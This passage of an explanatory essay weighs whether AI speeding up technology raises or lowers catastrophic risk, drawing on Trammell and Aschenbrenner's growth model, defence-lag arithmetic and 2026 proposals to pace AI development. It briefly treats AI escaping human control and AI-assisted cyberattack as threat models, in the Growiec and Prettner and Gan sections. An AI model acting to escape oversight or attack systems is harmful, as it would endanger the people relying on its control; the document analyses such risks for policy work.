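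None of the findings above meets all three conditions. The flaws that Mythos Preview and Astra found are new, and AI did much of the work. But nobody has shown that any of these flaws could cause harm on the required scale, or how long people would have taken to find them. The attacks that the NCSC describes used known weaknesses. In biology, the two studies involved known procedures, and Anthropic judges that its models fall short of enabling novel weapons. A secret weapons programme would leave no public evidence, so the lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring.

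The strongest candidate for a technology that could become dangerous and that AI is already bringing sooner is AI's own ability to attack computers. If METR is right about how much AI contributes to Anthropic's research, the company's models improve about 1.6 times as fast as they would without it, so an ability that would have taken 16 months to develop takes ten. METR's figure comes from one company and from general tasks, and it may not hold for cyberattack. If it does, AI is already speeding up the development of this ability, which needs no laboratory.

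## Whether faster arrival means more danger in total

AI could bring every dangerous technology sooner and still leave people safer overall, if it also shortens the time they are exposed to each danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year (an invented figure) until better technology makes the world safe. If that takes a hundred years, the total risk is 18%. If AI fits the same progress into ten years and the yearly risk stays at 0.2%, the total risk is 2%.

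That example includes only state risk, which people face for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear arsenals. Transition risk arises once, when people introduce a new technology, so moving faster doesn't automatically reduce it.

### Escaping danger sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) built an economic model of this question in *Existential Risk and Growth*. The model covers only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

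In the simplest version, the hazard rate *δ*, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total risk is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

and the chance of surviving is e^(−*X*). A level of technology that is twice as dangerous adds twice as much to *X*, but passing through it twice as fast halves what it adds. Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's.

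This works only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to keep *X* finite. If the rate starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is 13%. If it halves every 25 years because everything moves twice as fast, the chance is 7%. If it stays at 0.2% forever, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually with or without acceleration, though acceleration could make it happen sooner.

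Stopping progress isn't safe in this model either. If the yearly risk stays at 0.2%, the chance of catastrophe passes 50% after about 350 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again. If they kept repeating that century, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

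### Richer and more careful

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growing wealth could lower the hazard rate even if technology has raised it so far, though they admit that expecting this reversal may seem naive. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety.

In the fuller model, consumption is *Ax*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that society doesn't sacrifice for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^*α* *x*^*β*, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 2 in the simulation. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. But if society keeps its consumption at the old level and spends the whole gain on safety, *x* halves. Doubling *A* multiplies the hazard rate by two and halving *x* divides it by four, so the rate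 falls by half.

How much society spends on safety depends on a third parameter, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Long-term survival is possible only if *γ* is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard estimate in macroeconomics. At that value, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to about 35% of what it was. With *γ* at 1.5, the hazard rate rises for a time and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

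Their simulation starts in 1949. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2049, but by their formula it eventually halves only about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. Permanently speeding up progress tenfold would raise it to at least 96%, because it would cut the total hazard at least tenfold. That assumes safety policy keeps up with technology.

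In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk.

### When the pace itself is dangerous

A reader commenting on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft of the model, compares the problem to walking or running through rain. Someone who runs through falling rain gets less wet because they spend less time in it, and state risk works the same way. But if the drops hung motionless in the air, the runner would hit as many as the walker. Transition risk is like these hanging drops, or the balls in Bostrom's urn.

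Acceleration increases transition risk if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of new technology. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the pace raised to the power *ζ* (zeta). Progress that is ten times as fast makes each year 10^*ζ* times as dangerous but takes a tenth of the time, so the total danger changes by a factor of 10^(*ζ*−1). The total stays the same if *ζ* is 1 and rises tenfold if *ζ* is 2.

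The table combines both kinds of risk for a century's worth of progress, with *ζ* set to 2. At the ordinary pace, state risk is 0.2% a year and transition risk is 0.02% a year. These figures are invented.

| Pace of progress | Time taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of ordinary | 1,000 years | 86% | 0.2% | 86% |
| Ordinary | 100 years | 18% | 2% | 20% |
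| Three times | 33 years | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Ten times | 10 years | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Thirty times | 3.3 years | 0.7% | 45% | 45% |

Here the safest pace is about three times the ordinary one, and a tenfold acceleration is exactly as dangerous as no acceleration. The 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the same general point, that a steep enough rise in transition risk can limit the safest pace, but that pace stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

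Nobody has measured *ζ*, or how much of today's danger is state risk. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's post started from Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% risk from human-made dangers over the next century, and thought 0.3% to 4% would remain if growth stopped now. Another replied that most of today's danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so stopping growth would cut today's yearly risk by only about a fifth.

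Both could be right, because most of the century's risk may come from technologies that don't exist yet. Some of that future risk would be state risk. If someone learned how to make a much deadlier pathogen, for instance, the danger would last until people had a defence.

Good policy can make a fast pace less dangerous. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs about the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky experiments, so the same spending can protect against several dangers at once. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a brief acceleration increases total transition risk only when *ζ* is above 5, compared with 1 without such policy.

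But that higher threshold applies only once society starts making sacrifices for safety, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. They regard this late start as an unappealing feature of a simple model, since people already make some sacrifices. Some kinds of protection, such as safety equipment that every laboratory must buy, also have to grow with the number of experiments.

### Technologies without a defence

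Transition risk could rise steeply as dangerous technologies arrive faster, because people need time to develop defences. If they develop each defence separately, the average number of dangerous technologies without a defence is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each defence takes. If each defence takes five years, that average is 0.5 when one dangerous technology arrives per decade and five when ten do.

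Ten technologies that each spend five years without a defence add up to 50 technology-years of exposure, whether they arrive over a century or over a decade. Faster arrival increases the total danger only if several undefended technologies are worse together than apart, or if there are too many at once for people to handle.

Dangerous technologies could do more harm together than separately if, say, a cyberattack shut down hospitals during an engineered pandemic. If technologies arrive at random, at least two would be unguarded at once 9% of the time at the slower rate and 96% of the time at the faster one.

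People could also run out of capacity to develop defences. Suppose a new technology arrives each year, and one group of experts has to develop all ten defences one after another, spending five years on each. The first technology is undefended for five years, but the tenth is undefended for 41. Total exposure rises from 50 technology-years to 230. Something similar has already happened with software, where AI has found flaws much faster than people have repaired them.

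If AI also cuts the time needed for each defence from five years to six months, the average number of unguarded technologies returns to 0.5. Total exposure falls to five technology-years, a tenth of the total without AI. So a tenfold acceleration could reduce the danger tenfold or increase it several-fold, depending on how quickly defences follow.

### When protection keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. In it, safety improves with time while danger increases with technology, so faster technological progress brings more danger without bringing protection any sooner.

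People don't make decisions faster just because technology advances faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's sped-up Cuban missile crisis illustrates. A country that votes every four years holds 25 elections in a century, but it would hold only two or three if a century's worth of progress happened in a decade. Governments took 23 years after the first atomic bomb to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. At ten times the pace, 230 years' worth of progress would happen in that time.

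The table shows how much this could matter, again using invented figures. It assumes that the hazard rate starts at 0.2%, and that technology alone would double it every 50 years while protection alone would halve it every 25. Together they halve it every 50 years. AI then changes the pace for one decade, after which both return to normal.

| What AI makes ten times as fast for a decade | Chance that a catastrophe ever happens |
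|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Dangerous technology and protection | 5% |
| Dangerous technology only | 38% |
| Protection only | 2% |

If dangerous technology arrived ten times as fast, protection would have to develop 5.5 times as fast to keep the total at 13%. AI could speed up some of that protection by drafting laws, checking that countries obey treaties and designing defences. It would do less to shorten the time that rival governments need to trust one another.

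Protection may also be harder to speed up. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post cites two arguments about advanced AI itself. Wei Dai argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If safety work is harder to divide, safety research would have a lower *λ* in the idea production function. If *λ* were 1 for dangerous technology and 0.5 for protection, ten times the effort would initially speed up dangerous technology 10 times but protection only 3.2 times, well short of 5.5.

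*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) argues that because the risk from technology is already too high to sustain, speeding up technology without improving governance would increase it, a conclusion Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject. But if today's risk is unsustainable, staying at today's level of technology isn't safe either. The argument works only if governance can improve while technology stays at that level.

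### Whether wealth buys safety

The philosopher David Thorstad has emphasised that people mostly assert that today's danger is temporary, without defending the claim strongly. He also criticised an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which the danger came from producing consumer goods. That describes climate change reasonably well but engineered pandemics poorly, since the danger from pandemics depends on what people know how to do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied that their current model, in which technology itself raises the hazard rate, withstands his criticism.

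Even so, it assumes that people can always buy more safety by giving up enough consumption, which isn't true of every danger. Money can't stop a large asteroid without the technology to deflect it, and someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the available data seem consistent with economic models in which societies give safety more weight as they grow richer. This may not hold for technologies that countries compete to develop, because people can buy safer cars and cleaner air without worrying about what a rival country does.

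The researcher Carl Shulman makes this objection in a comment quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argues that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered. If they solved that problem, they could have high consumption and very little risk. The nuclear arms race supports his argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their warheads after growing much richer than they were in 1945.

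Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures could overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's finding that current policy is far from optimal. They also cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million, roughly a millionth of its output, specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the figure is much too low because it leaves out the cost of regulations and measures that also prevent smaller disasters. But the true amount would have to be thousands of times larger to reach even 1% of output.

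In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction by an AI that escapes human control. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low. If no amount of money could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to build transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people.

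This result and the case for faster growth both depend on extra consumption quickly losing value. Growiec and Prettner find that if welfare could keep rising without limit as people got richer, the benefits of AI could outweigh the risk of extinction. They reach a more cautious conclusion than Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly because they expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. Developers would have to make the AI safe on the first critical attempt, so greater wealth afterwards would come too late to help.

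*AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours faster progress, mentions Charles Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, although people might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer. It still suggests that slowing AI could be the biggest risk. That claim goes well beyond the model it cites, which concerns speeding up all technologies together, whereas AI may speed up software and mathematics much more than vaccine production or treaty negotiations.

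### Changing the order of discoveries

People who disagree about the overall pace can still agree to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technology development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may well do more to prevent catastrophic pandemics than changing the pace of all research. If a defence is ready before the danger arrives, there are no years in which people face it unprotected. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that several years of this strategy could be quite valuable if transformative AI arrives soon.

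The hard part is telling the two kinds of technology apart. Research on how a virus spreads can help people design a vaccine or a worse virus. The strategy is easiest to apply to technologies with little use as weapons, such as systems that clean indoor air, and hardest to apply to general abilities like those of AI.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the same reasoning to superintelligent AI. Delaying it gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also prolongs other risks that the AI might have reduced. If those other risks total 0.2% a year, a year's delay lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A year's delay that cut AI risk from 10% to 9% would easily be worth it, but one in which safety research made no progress would not.

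### Proposals to slow AI

Several people proposed in 2026 that AI companies should control the pace of development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Companies could pause work on more capable models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies could reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
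- Companies could use only older models for AI research, for example ones that are nine months behind their best.
- Outside assessors could limit the existential risk that each company creates, for example to 1% a month.

Dario Amodei also argued for pacing AI, saying that slower gains in ability could buy a year or two for safety research and testing.

Gan shows why slowing down isn't enough by itself. If a company makes the same advances over more months, the transition risk stays the same and the state risk lasts longer. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to make models safer, and nobody knows how much a month of research improves safety.

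His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project expects that transition to take 18 months at full speed and, in its worked example, gives a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. To keep the monthly risk under about 1%, researchers would have to make the final model 57 times safer, which means halving its risk 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 months.

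The company can't delay for as long as it likes, because a rival might overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows a year of delay, for a total of 30 months. Amodei's upper figure of two years would exceed the one-year limit unless rivals slowed down too.

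One policy in the model starts with safety research and delays development by a year. Because the company's computing power quadruples in that year, development can then follow the same path using an eighth of the computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for further safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

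These results show the conditions under which pacing would work, but not whether those conditions hold. The 75% risk and the productivity of safety research are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the model doesn't include the rival's decisions. McAleese also warns that a stockpile of computing power could increase the risk from AI. The same growth that lets a careful company catch up would let a careless one advance very quickly after a pause.

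A limit of 1% a month is also less strict than it sounds, because it allows one company an 11% risk over a year, and five companies a combined risk of about 45% if their risks are independent. Assessors would have to judge the risk accurately, which is much harder than checking how a company uses its computers. If they estimated a company's risk at 0.5% a month when it was 2%, the company would pass every assessment while running a risk of more than 20% a year.
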